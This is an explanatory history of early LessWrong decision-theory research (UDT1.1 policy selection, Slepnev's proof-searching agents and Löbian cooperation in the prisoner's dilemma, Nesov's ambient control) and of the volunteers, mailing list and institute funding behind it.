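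That has to be a mistake, because nobody can influence the digits of pi. Drescher suggested imagining many trials with different people and different digits. Out of 1,000 people who would take both boxes, about 100 see the million, and all of them have a zero. Out of 1,000 who would take one box, about 900 see the million, and none of them has a zero. The choice affects only which people see a full box. Each group still has about 100 zeros in total, so the billion adds the same $100 million to both averages in the table.

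A TDT agent is supposed to recompute only what depends on its output, and Yudkowsky had drawn those dependencies by hand in the example of the number on a slip of paper. Drescher objected to the rule for drawing them. Yudkowsky had explained logical dependence as what an agent with limited computing power can infer about one computation by supposing an output for another. By that definition, the digit does depend on your choice once you have seen the million.

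One reader drew a causal graph and argued that a TDT agent could make this error only by following an arrow backwards, from the full box to the digit. Drescher answered that he meant a logical link, of the kind Yudkowsky had added to the graphs, rather than a causal one. Yudkowsky proposed two revisions, but Drescher thought neither was definite enough to assess. The objection therefore showed that TDT needed a definition of logical dependence narrower than "what I could infer", not that every version of the theory fails. Yudkowsky had not yet supplied such a definition.

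Dai wrote the problem out as a world program for UDT1. The program computes the digit and what the agent's procedure S would return on seeing the million, fills the box accordingly, and adds a billion if the digit is zero. The agent compares the averages over both possible values of the digit, as in the table, and takes one box. It avoids the error because it never infers anything about the digit from the full box.

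Drescher agreed that this was the right answer but doubted that the theory had produced it. Someone could write a different world program for the same story, with the dependence between choice and digit built in, and UDT1 would then give the wrong answer. By choosing the program, Dai had already decided what depended on the agent's choice, which a decision theory was supposed to work out. Another participant replied that the program was part of the problem's description, and no more questionable than a description in English. That is reasonable for a forum puzzle, but an AI that has to form its own model of the world gets no such description. Dai had made the same point against Slepnev's oracle the previous August.

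### Two copies who must choose differently

The same month, Dai found a fault in his own theory, UDT1. He had often described it as finding the best overall strategy and then doing whatever that strategy prescribes for the input received. But the theory as he had written it took the input and looked for the best single output, on the assumption that this would result in the best strategy, and he found a case in which it doesn't.

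Omega has copied you and given the copies different numbers, 1 and 2. You are number 1. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

A UDT1 agent with the input "1" has to ask what its choosing A would imply about the copy with the input "2". Dai considered both possible answers:

- If choosing A implies that the other copy also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that the other chooses B. The copies always match and get $0.
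- If choosing A implies that the other copy chooses B, then by symmetry choosing B implies that the other chooses A. Both options appear to be worth $10, so the agent may as well choose A. But the other copy goes through the same reasoning and also chooses A, and they get $0.

If each copy tossed a coin, that would help only partly, because two independent tosses differ half the time and yield $5 on average. The copies have the same code and goal, and they know everything about the situation. They fail because each looks for the best action given its link to the other, and no such link determines which one should say A.

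Dai's repair, UDT1.1, has the agent set its input aside at first. It lists every policy, that is, every complete mapping from inputs to outputs, and works out what would follow if it implemented each one. Here there are four:

| Policy | Output for copy 1 | Output for copy 2 | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | A | A | $0 |
| S2 | B | B | $0 |
| S3 | A | B | $10 |
| S4 | B | A | $10 |

S3 and S4 are equally good, so the agent needs a fixed way to break the tie, such as taking whichever comes first in the list. Both copies go through the same list and choose S3. Each copy looks up its own number only after choosing, and one answers A and the other B. The UDT1 agents went wrong when two actions tied, because each copy could break the tie only for itself. Choosing between policies avoids this problem, because any policy the agents pick already assigns an action to each of them.

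Dai thought many readers had missed the point. They explained how they would solve the problem themselves, which he agreed was easy. He was asking what algorithm would solve it along with every other problem an agent might meet, and whether reasoning about logical correlations could be enough. One reader, who thought the aim was just to make the right decisions, didn't see why it mattered whether correlation alone was enough.

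A more technical objection was that UDT1 did not need repair. Dai had never said how an agent's mathematical intuition reaches its conclusions, so a designer could give a UDT1 agent an intuition that assumes copy 1 says A and copy 2 says B. Copy 1 would then expect $10 from A and nothing from B, copy 2 would expect the reverse, and both would be right. Critics called this cheating, since the designer has solved the problem and built the solution into the intuition. The objection does show that the bug does not follow from the formalism alone, because Dai's argument also assumes that the intuition treats the two copies alike. UDT1.1 succeeds even under that assumption.

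Dai suspected that TDT had the same bug, but did not understand the theory well enough to be sure. With the repair, his view came close to the one Nesov had held the previous August, that an updateless agent chooses a whole strategy.

The formulas in McAllister's later restatement of the theory make the change easy to see. In UDT1, the mathematical intuition M takes an input, an output and a sequence of execution histories, and returns the probability of those histories if the agent were to give that output for that input. In UDT1.1, a policy f takes the place of the input and the output. The agent calculates the expected utility of each policy:

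EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The sum is over every sequence of histories E that the world programs might produce, and U(E) is how much the agent values that sequence. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest value and, on receiving input X, returns f*(X). The calculation uses no observations, so an agent with a good enough memory has to do it only once.

An ideal agent could check every policy, but a real program could not, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With two possible outputs, there are 4 policies for 2 inputs, 1,024 for 10, and more than 10³⁰ for 100.

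### What policy selection leaves open

Dai's example made him doubt his earlier hope that agents with different goals might reach a fair outcome if each pursued its own goal and took logical correlations into account. If such reasoning could not coordinate even two copies of one agent, it seemed unlikely to produce fairness between agents with different goals. UDT1.1 does not help with that, because agents with different source code do not choose from a common list. Dai thought it might be necessary, as Slepnev had proposed, to first specify a fair way to merge the agents' preferences and then work out how to get the agents to join.

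The mathematical intuition also remained a placeholder. The agent still needed to know what would follow if its fixed program did something it does not do. Dai's change meant only that this question now applied to whole policies instead of single outputs.

Policy selection also deals only with observations. An agent that picks its policy before looking at the coin can still use digits of pi that it calculates while choosing. By 2013, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* had turned Nesov's problem into an argument that treating observations and calculations differently is inconsistent. Suppose that an AI expects to face counterfactual mugging with the millionth digit of pi and can't calculate the digit. It has to write a program to play on its behalf, and the program will have enough computing power to calculate the digit. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay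 if Omega asks, which amounts to deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Any AI that bets on unknown digits at roughly even odds will accept, so it will write a program that still pays after calculating that the digit is even.

The same reasoning applies to the AI's own future self. To be reflectively consistent, it would have to keep its original probabilities for mathematical statements forever, and keep paying even after the answer had become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. It would still care about worlds it knew to be impossible, and it would need a definite idea of what those worlds contain, which is difficult when they contradict the rest of mathematics. If it updated on its calculations instead, then at some earlier time it would have wanted to prevent itself from doing so.

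Nobody has found a generally accepted solution. About thirteen years after the 2010 discussions, a participant returned to the open problems and wrote that agents should apparently be "logically updateless", but that how to do this without causing other problems was unsolved. Some recent critics doubt that this is the right aim. They accept that a policy chosen in advance is best by the agent's prior, but argue that in a complicated world an agent bound by its early opinions may do worse on average, because those opinions may be bad and other agents may be bound by incompatible ones. LessWrong members were still citing Nesov's problem in 2024 and 2025.

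## Choosing by proof search: Slepnev's programs and Nesov's ambient control, 2010

Dai's updateless agent relied on a "mathematical intuition" to work out what would follow from each of its possible outputs, and by mid-2010 nobody had explained how to build that intuition. Slepnev then found a replacement that a programmer could write down in full. For each possible output, his agent searches for proofs of what the world program returns if the agent gives that output, then picks the output with the best proven result.

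The main account is Slepnev (2010), *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a LessWrong post of 12 August that began as an email to a private mailing list. Its title refers to the puzzle of what it means to say a deterministic program could have returned a different output.

### An agent that looks for proofs

Slepnev's model consists of two deterministic programs that take no input. A() is the agent, and it returns a number that stands for an action. U() is the world, which calls A() and returns the utility of the outcome. (Slepnev called them agent() and world(), and participants later shortened the names.) A() has access to the source code of both programs. Its programmer wants U() to return as high a number as possible, but has to write A() without knowing which U() will call it.

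In Newcomb's problem, let 1 stand for taking one box and 2 for taking both. The world program is then:

```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if A() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if A() == 2 else 0)
```

The call to A() in the third line is the predictor's forecast, and the call in the last line is the agent's own choice. A() works as follows:

1. It generates every proof up to a fixed maximum length in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.
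2. It keeps each theorem of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u".
3. When the search is over, it finds the theorem with the largest u and returns the corresponding a.

The two theorems the agent needs here have short proofs. If A() = 1, neither condition in the code holds, so box2 is 1,000,000, the last line adds nothing, and U() = 1,000,000. If A() = 2, both conditions hold, so box2 is 0, the last line adds 1,000, and U() = 1,000. These proofs use the code of U() but not the code of A(). The agent finds both theorems, returns 1, and gets the million.

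This leaves open whether the search could also find a theorem that two-boxing pays a billion. In logic, an "if" statement with a false premise counts as true. A() returns only one value, so every "if" statement that assumes it returns the other value is true. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) gives the example that, in a deterministic universe, it is true that a different choice would have made Santa appear.

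Slepnev answers that the theorem with the largest u always comes true, because the agent makes its premise true by acting on it. Suppose the agent found a proof that two-boxing pays a billion. That would be the best result on its list, so it would take both boxes. The premise would then be true, so U() would have to return a billion. But the code returns 1,000, so the formal system would have proved a falsehood. If the system proves only true statements, the search cannot find such a theorem.

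One commenter explained why the rejected action also seems to have a single definite result. If the agent could prove two different payoffs for two-boxing, it could derive a contradiction from "A() = 2", and from that any payoff at all, including one above a million. It would therefore two-box, which again makes the system prove a falsehood. So although two-boxing is logically impossible for this agent, the agent never derives a contradiction from "A() = 2". Slepnev called this "a workable concept of 'could'".

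The guarantee covers only the action the agent takes. Another reader noted that a proof that some other action turns out badly may be valid merely because the agent does not take that action. Such proofs, which participants later called spurious, caused trouble for related programs, but they do no harm in this example as long as the search is long enough to find the theorem about one-boxing.

### What the agent cannot prove about itself

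The reasoning above shows that A() returns 1, and a reader asked why A() could not follow the same reasoning. If it did, it would prove that A() = 2 is false. It could then prove that two-boxing pays a billion, and it would two-box.

The agent cannot follow the reasoning because the reasoning assumes that the formal system is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The agent also cannot learn its output by tracing its own run step by step. Such a trace would amount to a proof that A() = 1, but it includes the whole search, so it is far longer than any proof the agent checks.

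Another reader suggested giving the agent an axiom that it always takes the action with the higher utility. Nesov showed that this leads to a contradiction. From the axiom and the two theorems about Newcomb's problem, the agent proves that it will not two-box. The statement "if the agent two-boxes, it gets a billion" is then true because its premise is false, so by the same axiom the agent will not one-box either. The rule for choosing therefore has to be in the agent's program, not among its axioms. Drescher's agent had gone wrong in the same way, by reasoning from the fact that it always chooses the best option.

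Some readers thought the proofs were unnecessary because the agent could replace each call to A() with 1, run U(), do the same with 2, and compare the results. Slepnev had proposed something close to this under Dai's post a year earlier, but Dai had doubted it because an AI would have to recognise for itself which parts of the world were predicting it. The proof search partly addresses this problem. If U() contains a different program that provably returns the same value as A(), the agent can take that into account, whereas substitution would miss it.

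### Löb's theorem

Slepnev had arrived at this agent by generalising a program he had posted in July for the prisoner's dilemma. To see how that program works, one needs a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems that, like Peano arithmetic, are strong enough to express facts about their own proofs:

If the system proves "if P is provable, then P", then the system proves P.

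Here P is any statement, and "provable" means provable in that same system. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "if P is provable, then P" only if it also proves P. This may seem surprising, since the conditional says only that P is true if the system proves it. If Peano arithmetic proved "if 2 = 3 is provable, then 2 = 3", it would also prove 2 = 3. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove that 2 = 3 is unprovable, which is Gödel's result again.

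The theorem limits what a system can prove about its own reliability. But it can also be used constructively, because a programmer can design a program to make the "if" statement true.

### Programs that cooperate by finding proofs

In *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), Slepnev began with a puzzle about a single program that has access to its own source code. The program checks every proof up to length 3^^^^3, a number too large to write out in digits. It returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and 0 otherwise.

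Löb's theorem suggests that the program returns 1, although either output seems possible at first sight. If a proof exists, the program returns 1 and the proof is correct, and if none exists, it returns 0. Let P be "this program returns 1". If P is provable, the program finds the proof and returns 1, so P is true. The system can prove this implication from the program's code, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves P.

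This argument has a gap, because the program checks only proofs up to a limit and Löb's theorem has no limit. Slepnev, who had studied the subject for four days and warned that he might be wrong, had to redo Löb's proof while keeping track of lengths. His version is on the forum's wiki, where Cousin it, in *AI cooperation in practice*, uses a program that searches for a proof that it returns 1, then for a proof that it returns 2, then 3, and otherwise returns 0. Let N be the maximum length for each search, and write Prov(n, P) for "P has a proof of length at most n". The proof needs a series of limits, n1 to n6, which grow quickly but all stay below N. Slepnev's twelve steps come down to these:

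1. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if Prov(n1, L), then P". Gödel's technique for self-reference makes this possible.
2. Read off from the code that if Prov(n6, P), then P. The limit n6 is below N, so the program would find such a proof in its first search and return 1.
3. Suppose that Prov(n1, L). A somewhat longer proof then establishes that L has this short proof. By step 1, L and the fact that L has a short proof together imply P. Combining the proofs gives a proof of P of length at most n5.
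4. Since n5 is below n6, P follows by step 2. So if Prov(n1, L), then P.
5. Step 4 has just established the sentence that is equivalent to L, so L is proved.
6. If n1 is large enough for the proof of L to fit, then Prov(n1, L).
7. P follows from steps 4 and 6.

The whole argument is itself a proof of P that is much shorter than N. The program finds it and returns 1.

Dai asked why n1 could be big enough in step 6 and still be below N. The proof mentions all the limits, so raising them might also lengthen the proof, leaving the limits always too small. Slepnev replied that the proof's length depends on how complicated the limits are to specify, not on how large they are. The expression "3^^^^3" is only six characters long, but it sets a limit large enough for any proof of this kind.

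Another reader asked why the same argument would not show that the wiki program returns 2. The argument fails at step 2 because the program returns 2 only after failing to find a proof that it returns 1. To show that a proof of "2" leads to the output 2, the system would have to show that it does not also prove "1", and therefore that it is consistent at least for proofs up to length N. Checking every proof up to that length would settle this, but the record of the check would be exponentially longer than N.

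### From one program to two

The more important puzzle concerns two programs, A and B, which play the prisoner's dilemma and can read both source codes. A searches all proofs up to its limit for one showing that A and B return the same value. If it finds one, it returns 1 (cooperate); otherwise it returns 0 (defect). B does the same, but may use a different formal system and limit.

Nearly the same proof shows that both programs cooperate. P is now the statement "A and B return the same value", and Prov(n, P) means that each program's system has a proof of P of length at most n. The limits n1 to n6 must be below both programs' search limits. If both systems have a proof of P of length at most n6, both programs find a proof and return 1, so P is true. Both systems can prove this from the two programs' source code, which gives step 2. The other steps work as before. Each system must be strong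 enough for the argument, but the two need not be equivalent.

Yudkowsky's timeless agents could avoid an endless regress in this game only if they had the same reasoning and payoffs. Slepnev's programs avoid it because each completes a finite proof search instead of simulating the other, and both searches succeed.

Programs that cooperate when their opponent's source code is identical to their own were already familiar, and the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz had studied them in 2004. But two programs that differ only in a comment or a variable name would fail this test, and Slepnev had in mind an AI built by humans meeting one built by aliens. Tests on a program's text take less computation than proofs, and people still use them. On the podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), AXRP's host Daniel Filan recalled a tournament in which many entries cooperated if they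 found a particular string of characters in the opponent's code. He thought such tricks could be better than nothing for a program that cannot do much computation on its opponent.

Slepnev's program A also avoids being exploited by a program B that always defects. A cooperates only after proving that both programs return the same value. If A cooperated with this B, the values would differ, so the proved statement would be false. If A's proof system proves only truths, A therefore searches to the end without finding such a proof, and defects. Several readers found this hard because they confused truth with provability. One argued that if A and B were both about to return 0, their outputs would match, so each should switch to 1. Slepnev answered that the outputs would match, but neither program would have proved it. A program with the proposed change would cooperate with every opponent, including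 those that always defect.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, later developed the idea within provability logic, the logic of what a formal system can prove. They built agents that can cooperate with each other even when their code differs, and that never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

### Cooperation does not settle what is fair

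If B always cooperates, A cooperates too, although it would gain more by defecting. Nesov suggested that A first look for a proof of the most profitable outcome, in which it defects while B cooperates, and defect if it found one. If that search failed, A would look for a proof that both cooperate.

A reader objected that A's cooperation now depends on the failure of the earlier search. To prove that it will cooperate, A has to prove that the search fails, and a formal system cannot in general prove that it has no proof of a given statement. Nesov agreed, and found it "a bit disturbing" that the problem had gone unnoticed for so long. Making the earlier search much shorter than the later one might solve the problem. The later search can then include a proof that lists every short proof and shows that none works. This takes a great deal of computation, and nobody in the discussion wrote out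 a complete proof that it works.

Even so, it would not settle which outcome two programs should choose when each does better under a different one. Slepnev held that enforcing an agreement and finding a fair one are separate problems, and that proof search helps only with enforcement. In his example, each of two players names a number of dollars. If the numbers add up to at most 10, each player gets the amount it named, and otherwise both get nothing. Suppose a program names 5 when it plays against itself, and makes as much as it can against any opponent whose move is fixed. Against a program that always names 9, it will name 1. An opponent therefore gets more by always naming 9 than by using the same program, so two copies of the program are not in equilibrium.

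A reader replied that this depends on why the other program names 9. If someone chose that program because they foresaw that the agent would answer 1, a good agent should recognise that its answer affects which program it faces, and refuse. If the choice had nothing to do with the agent, refusing would only cost it a dollar. The reader could not formalise this distinction, which resembles the one Yudkowsky had tried to draw the year before between threats and offers.

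The August agent, which maximises utility, also cooperates less readily than the July program. If U() calls A() for both players in the prisoner's dilemma, A() proves that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, so it cooperates. But Slepnev could not show that two utility maximisers cooperate if their payoffs differ even slightly. The July program cooperates if a single suitable proof exists, so the other player only has to show that there is one. To predict the August agent, which acts on the best theorem it finds, the other player must also show that the agent finds no theorem with a higher payoff, and this again requires a proof of consistency.

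### Controlling a program whose output is fixed

In *Controlling Constant Programs*, published on 5 September, Nesov (2010) uses Slepnev's model to explain what an agent controls. The argument starts from the observation that U() has no parameters. In an ordinary control problem, such as setting a thermostat, an adjustable quantity determines the result. U() has no such quantity. Even its calls to A() don't supply one, because A() is also a program with a fixed output, and its code can be pasted into U() in place of each call. The combined program has nothing left to adjust and can return only one number.

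Nesov explains that the output of U() is fixed, but the agent may not know it because it has proved only a limited number of facts about U(). The agent normally cannot prove statements about its own action, such as "A() = 1", but it can make them true. If it has proved that A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000, then making A() = 1 true also settles the output of U(). In this sense, the agent controls the output even though it was already fixed.

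He called a statement that justifies an action in this way a moral argument. In Newcomb's problem, the moral argument for taking one box is the two theorems from Slepnev's post, joined by "and". The theorem about the action the agent takes correctly describes the actual outcome, while the other has a false premise and so gives no information about the world.

To show why the agent must discover where its control lies, Nesov changed the world program so that the predictor is a separate piece of code:

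```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if predictor() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if A() == 2 else 0)
```

The function predictor() returns the same value as A(), but its code may look very different. Someone who looks only for calls to A() will find just the one in the last line. They will treat the content of box2 as given, conclude that taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the predictor did, and lose the million, as a causal theorist would. If the agent proves that predictor() = A(), it can derive the same two theorems as before, and it takes one box.

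The mistake is even easier to make if the programmer passes the agent's action to the world program as an explicit parameter. The parameter then seems to be the only thing the agent affects, although the agent's link to the prediction matters just as much. Nesov advised replacing such parameters with the code that produces their values and letting the agent work out every dependence from scratch.

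In Nesov's version, the agent finds the dependence by proof, which partly answers Drescher's objection that Dai had built it into his world program. But someone still has to supply a correct definition of the world, and Nesov did not explain how an agent would get one from experience.

### Where "ambient" comes from

Nesov, who coined the term, calls this kind of control "ambient control" in *Controlling Constant Programs*, and the theory that studies it "ambient decision theory (ADT)". He chose the word "ambient" because the agent may affect its environment from anywhere that some fact depends on its decision, rather than from one location. Part of the agent's work is to find those places.

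Nesov had been using the term before that post. On 12 August, Slepnev had already credited "Vladimir Nesov's idea of 'ambient control'", and claimed only the specific formalisation for himself. According to Slepnev, ambient control built on Dai's updateless theory, which in turn built on Yudkowsky's timeless theory. Nesov gives a similar history, crediting Yudkowsky with the idea that a decision can control the world at more than one point, Dai with the first scheme in which the agent infers those points itself, and Slepnev with an explicit algorithm for doing this. When Nesov raised the idea of treating the world program as a description of what the agent wants, Slepnev said he would rather leave it to Nesov and Dai to write about that.

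The forum's wiki entry, *Ambient decision theory*, describes ADT as a variant of updateless decision theory that replaces Dai's mathematical intuition with first-order logic, the standard logic for stating axioms such as Peano's. Dai's main concern had been that an agent should not discard possibilities it can still affect, while Nesov's was how a decision can determine what a fixed definition refers to.

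### Preference as a definition

Nesov generalized this on 7 October in *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control* (2010). He replaced the two programs with two symbols, A for the actual action and O for the actual outcome, and gave each a definition in a formal theory. The definition can be the text of a program or any set of axioms that picks out the right value. The outcome can therefore be an infinite set or any other mathematical structure, and the agent's world no longer has to be something a computer could run.

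The agent has to work from these definitions without knowing the values. Suppose it knew from the start that O = 1000, and then proved that action 1 leads to O = 500. Action 1 would then lead to two different outcomes, which is a contradiction, so the agent could also prove that action 1 leads to O = 100,000. It would take action 1 because of that proof, and its theory would turn out to be inconsistent. So a consistent agent that can still prove different outcomes for different actions cannot already have proved which outcome is actual.

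The agent needs only to rank the outcomes, so Nesov replaced O with U, the actual utility. He called the definition of U the agent's preference. A utility function, in his sense, is a function F that meets two conditions:

- The agent can prove that F(A) = U.
- For each possible action X, the agent can prove a specific value for F(X).

In Newcomb's problem, F(1) = 1,000,000 and F(2) = 1,000. The second condition excludes the trivial function that gives the actual utility for every action. That function satisfies the first condition, but it is useless because the agent does not know the actual utility. Nesov also argued that there is only one utility function for the available actions. If two such functions gave different values for an action, the agent could derive a contradiction from assuming it takes that action.

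Decision theorists usually take the function from actions to utilities as given. In Nesov's version, the problem defines the action and the utility separately. Most of the agent's work is finding the function that connects them, after which choosing the action with the highest utility is easy.

Nesov concluded that an agent can in principle control anything that has a definition, including purely mathematical objects. For most definitions, though, the agent will find only one possible outcome, whatever it does. A reader elsewhere on the forum thought this stretched the word "control". You can change whether the number of your open eyes is odd or even, but it seems strange to say that you control the abstract function that gives the answer. Nesov replied that he was clarifying the usual notion and that ordinary physical control was a special case of it.

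### What the proof search gained and what it gave up

Unlike Dai's theory, Slepnev's agent is a definite algorithm, and anyone who accepts the axioms can check what it does in a given problem. It also showed that an agent that knows its own code completely can still compare alternatives, which had been the point of the August post.

The guarantee is limited to problems that Slepnev called "fair", in which U() depends only on the value that A() returns, not on the agent's code or on how long it takes to decide. The agent also receives no observations. Nesov thought this limitation was easy to fix, because A() can return a whole policy, as in Dai's UDT1.1.

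The model can also include ordinary chance. In counterfactual mugging, U() can return the average over both results of the coin toss. The agent then proves that paying gives $4,950 and refusing gives $0, so it pays. But the model cannot represent uncertainty about logic itself. If the agent cannot prove exactly what U() returns for some action, it leaves that action off its list, however strong the evidence in its favour. For an agent that finds no theorems at all, Slepnev could only suggest returning zero or choosing at random.

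Nesov tried to add logical uncertainty by letting the agent make unproven assumptions. The agent would look for theorems of the form "if X and A() = a, then U() = u", where X is any assumption, and give more weight to shorter assumptions. Slepnev pointed out that X could be a falsehood such as "0 = 1", which is very short and implies any payoff.

Going back to Dai's approach and assigning probabilities to statements has a different problem. A reader illustrated it with a world that returns 1,000 if A() = 1 and 5 otherwise. Suppose the agent gives 99% probability to "if A() = 1, then U() = 1" and to "if A() = 2, then U() = 5". It then chooses action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are true, the first because its premise is false. So even a source of probabilities that is never wrong can lead the agent to give up 995. Slepnev had tried to make Dai's mathematical intuition work and had come to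 think it could not. Proving anything about it would require assuming that it was far better behaved than human mathematical intuition is.

The search also requires an enormous amount of computing power. Slepnev guessed that the proof of cooperation would be about 10,000 bits long, so a program that tries every proof in turn would have to check about 2^10,000 of them. By one reader's rough estimate, a home computer could search proofs of up to about 50 bits, and a computer the size of the universe up to about 500. Shortcuts might help, if the program falls back on the full search when they fail. Another reader proposed that the programs exchange proofs, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. When questioned, he conceded that both programs would need the same definition of an acceptable proof, which brought back the fragility of comparing source code.

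Slepnev called the agent "completely impractical" and said he wanted to solve simple problems under ideal conditions before turning to realistic ones. More computing power would not have removed every difficulty. In 2011 the participants discussed a problem in which an agent does worse because it can compute more than its predictor.

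## The private mailing list and the exchange between volunteers and institute staff

Drescher had sent that problem, "agent simulates predictor", to decision-theory-workshop, a private mailing list on Google Groups, in April 2010. Slepnev posted it on LessWrong in May 2011, with Drescher's permission, as an example for readers who had asked what went on at the list. He then asked whether LessWrong could produce the insights that such problems needed, or whether the list's subscribers should "keep working as a small clique".

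### What outsiders know about the list

It is unclear who founded the list or when. Drescher's message, which Timelines Wiki dates to April 2010, is the earliest dated trace of it. In 2011 a subscriber gave out the list's address on LessWrong but was unsure who administered it and could approve new members. The list was private but not very secret. Two readers of that exchange, one of whom had not known the list existed, asked about its archive and got the address.

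Outsiders cannot read the archive, so they cannot count the members or the messages, see which proposals failed there, or check who first had an idea that later appeared on the forum. They have to rely on what subscribers mentioned elsewhere, usually in passing.

Nesov said in 2014 that the list had hosted discussions of UDT and ADT. The history of Drescher's problem gives some idea of how these discussions went. Drescher said he had distilled the problem from versions of the prisoner's dilemma with a similar difficulty, which Dai and others had been discussing. Slepnev found a way to formalise the problem about a month before he posted it. By then Dai had a tentative new theory that solved it, but Slepnev joked that the margin, and his own brain, were too small to contain the theory. This was probably UDT2, which Dai proposed on the list that year. According to Timelines Wiki, Slepnev described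 the idea behind UDT2 in a blog post in September 2013, and Dai described it in a forum comment in January 2014.

One subscriber also asked the list whether decision theory had to be a very small part of building a general AI, and heard no strong argument that it did. To this subscriber, it therefore did not seem crazy that the right decision theory and a few other key technologies might be enough to build one. Someone on the forum replied that the basics of decision theory are simple, since you just maximise expected utility, and that the hard part is doing so efficiently.

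The list was often quiet. In 2011, a subscriber reported that nobody had posted for about a month, then added that Slepnev had just revived it. Someone also commented that year that the clique was "barely active" and that weeks or a month could pass between emails. By May 2014 the list was dormant, as Nesov mentioned in the thread *Announcing a google group for technical discussion of FAI* (2014), where "FAI" means friendly AI, or AI that is safe and beneficial. The person announcing the new group had never heard of the old one, and Nesov was not sure that starting another was better than reviving it.

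### Who was paid

Two of the main participants, Yudkowsky and Anna Salamon, worked for the institute. Yudkowsky was a research fellow (Cato Unbound, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*). Both also had other work. According to notes from February 2011 published by Open Philanthropy (2011), Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality, while Salamon and her colleague Carl Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas published in academia.

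The others worked on decision theory without a salary from the institute.

| Person | Position at the time | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Institute research fellow | TDT |
| Anna Salamon | Institute staff | 2009 posts on "could" and "would"; recruiting visiting fellows |
| Wei Dai | Programmer and cryptographer, supporting himself | UDT1, UDT1.1 and UDT2 |
| Vladimir Nesov | Volunteer, without institute funding in 2010 | Counterfactual mugging; ambient control |
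| Vladimir Slepnev | Programmer with a day job | Agents that choose by proof search |
| Gary Drescher | Computer scientist and author, outside the institute | Metacircular decision theory; objection to TDT; agent simulates predictor |
| McAllister | Forum member, outside the institute | Formal restatement of UDT |

Dai wrote in the thread *Has EY ever constructed AI of any form* that he disliked playing status games as much as Yudkowsky did, but could ignore them because he needed no outside funding for the work that interested him. He said Yudkowsky's plans depended on donors, most of whom were not experts in AI or decision theory and had little except status to judge him by.

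The institute also had research associates. According to *The Singularity Institute is expanding its research program*, they drew no salary, but the institute might, for example, pay their travel costs when they presented relevant work at a conference. A reader asked whether associates got enough support to do research full time. The reply was that they did not, because the institute lacked the funds, but that the programme let it support some extra research at almost no extra cost. The institute's strategic plan of August 2011 included recruiting more associates to work on open problems in friendly AI. In a newsletter a year later, its executive director, Muehlhauser (2012), reported that it had recruited several, along with about a dozen remote researchers.

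### Did this work need an institute?

Slepnev and Yudkowsky argued about this on the forum in the summer of 2010. Slepnev said he had no idea why anyone needed the institute. He argued that Yudkowsky could have kept a day job if academia did not suit him, and published his ideas online with the same impact. Slepnev worked as a programmer, went to the office once a week, and had more free time than he could fill.

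Yudkowsky replied that he could not have written what he had while holding another job, because he lacked the time, mental energy and focus. He was insulted by the suggestion that he could do his work in his spare time, and asked whether Slepnev would say the same to nuclear engineers or electricians. Nesov also thought Slepnev was making research sound too easy, because a difficult problem, especially one that nobody has stated clearly, takes thousands of hours of preparation, even if the steps look obvious afterwards.

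Slepnev's best example was Dai. Nobody had built on Yudkowsky's ideas more successfully, yet the institute did not employ Dai and had not got him interested in the subject. When Slepnev asked who at the institute apart from Yudkowsky did comparable work, another user listed Salamon, Shulman, Nick Tarleton and one other person. Tarleton promptly replied that he did no such work.

Dai did not accept the role Slepnev had given him. He said he worked on philosophical questions that interested him and happened to bear on friendly AI, not on friendly AI itself. If he wanted to build a friendly AI, he said, he would want secure funding, a full-time team and a building. He also said that most people have several interests, and that money and status affect which ones they pursue, perhaps without their noticing.

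Volunteers produced most of the theories of 2009 and 2010, which supports Slepnev, at least on small theoretical steps. But as Dai's answer shows, this arrangement depended on a few people who had both free time and a strong interest in the subject, and it gave them no reason to continue when their interests changed.

Nesov defended the institute on different grounds. Yudkowsky had been unable to interest enough qualified people in friendly AI, and had turned to blogging to find them. Nesov called the blogging a successful but "insanely inefficient" way of explaining the problem. Slepnev then asked Nesov, who had advanced the subject on the forum and the list, whether the institute funded his research. Nesov said it did not, and answered the rest by private email.

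During the argument, Yudkowsky told Slepnev that he would pay attention to him again if Slepnev did something in his free time as interesting as Yudkowsky's full-time work. Slepnev later told him this had been a good thing to say, because it had partly motivated his last two posts. Slepnev did not name the posts, but he wrote this just after the smoke from that summer's forest fires had cleared from Moscow, so he probably meant his posts on proof search. While he was writing them, he and his colleagues also launched a website with daily maps of the fires, which drew 40,000 visitors a day for a time.

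### Threads, letters and visits

Staff and volunteers exchanged most of their ideas in the forum's comment threads, as Yudkowsky, Dai, Nesov and Drescher did in August 2009. Some exchanges began in private. Drescher's objection to TDT came out of his correspondence with Yudkowsky, and Slepnev's August 2010 post began as an email to the list.

Visitors to the institute could also exchange ideas with staff in person. In the summer of 2009, 15 LessWrong members lived and worked in a large house in Santa Clara, California. That July, Yudkowsky posted a list of problems that TDT could not solve, at the request of someone in the summer programme. Later that year, in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, Salamon (2009) invited people to come at any time of year. The institute provided a room, meals and, if necessary, airfare, but no stipend. The current projects she listed included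 research and writing on decision theory "and other non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI", though some participants later doubted that decision theory was harmless.

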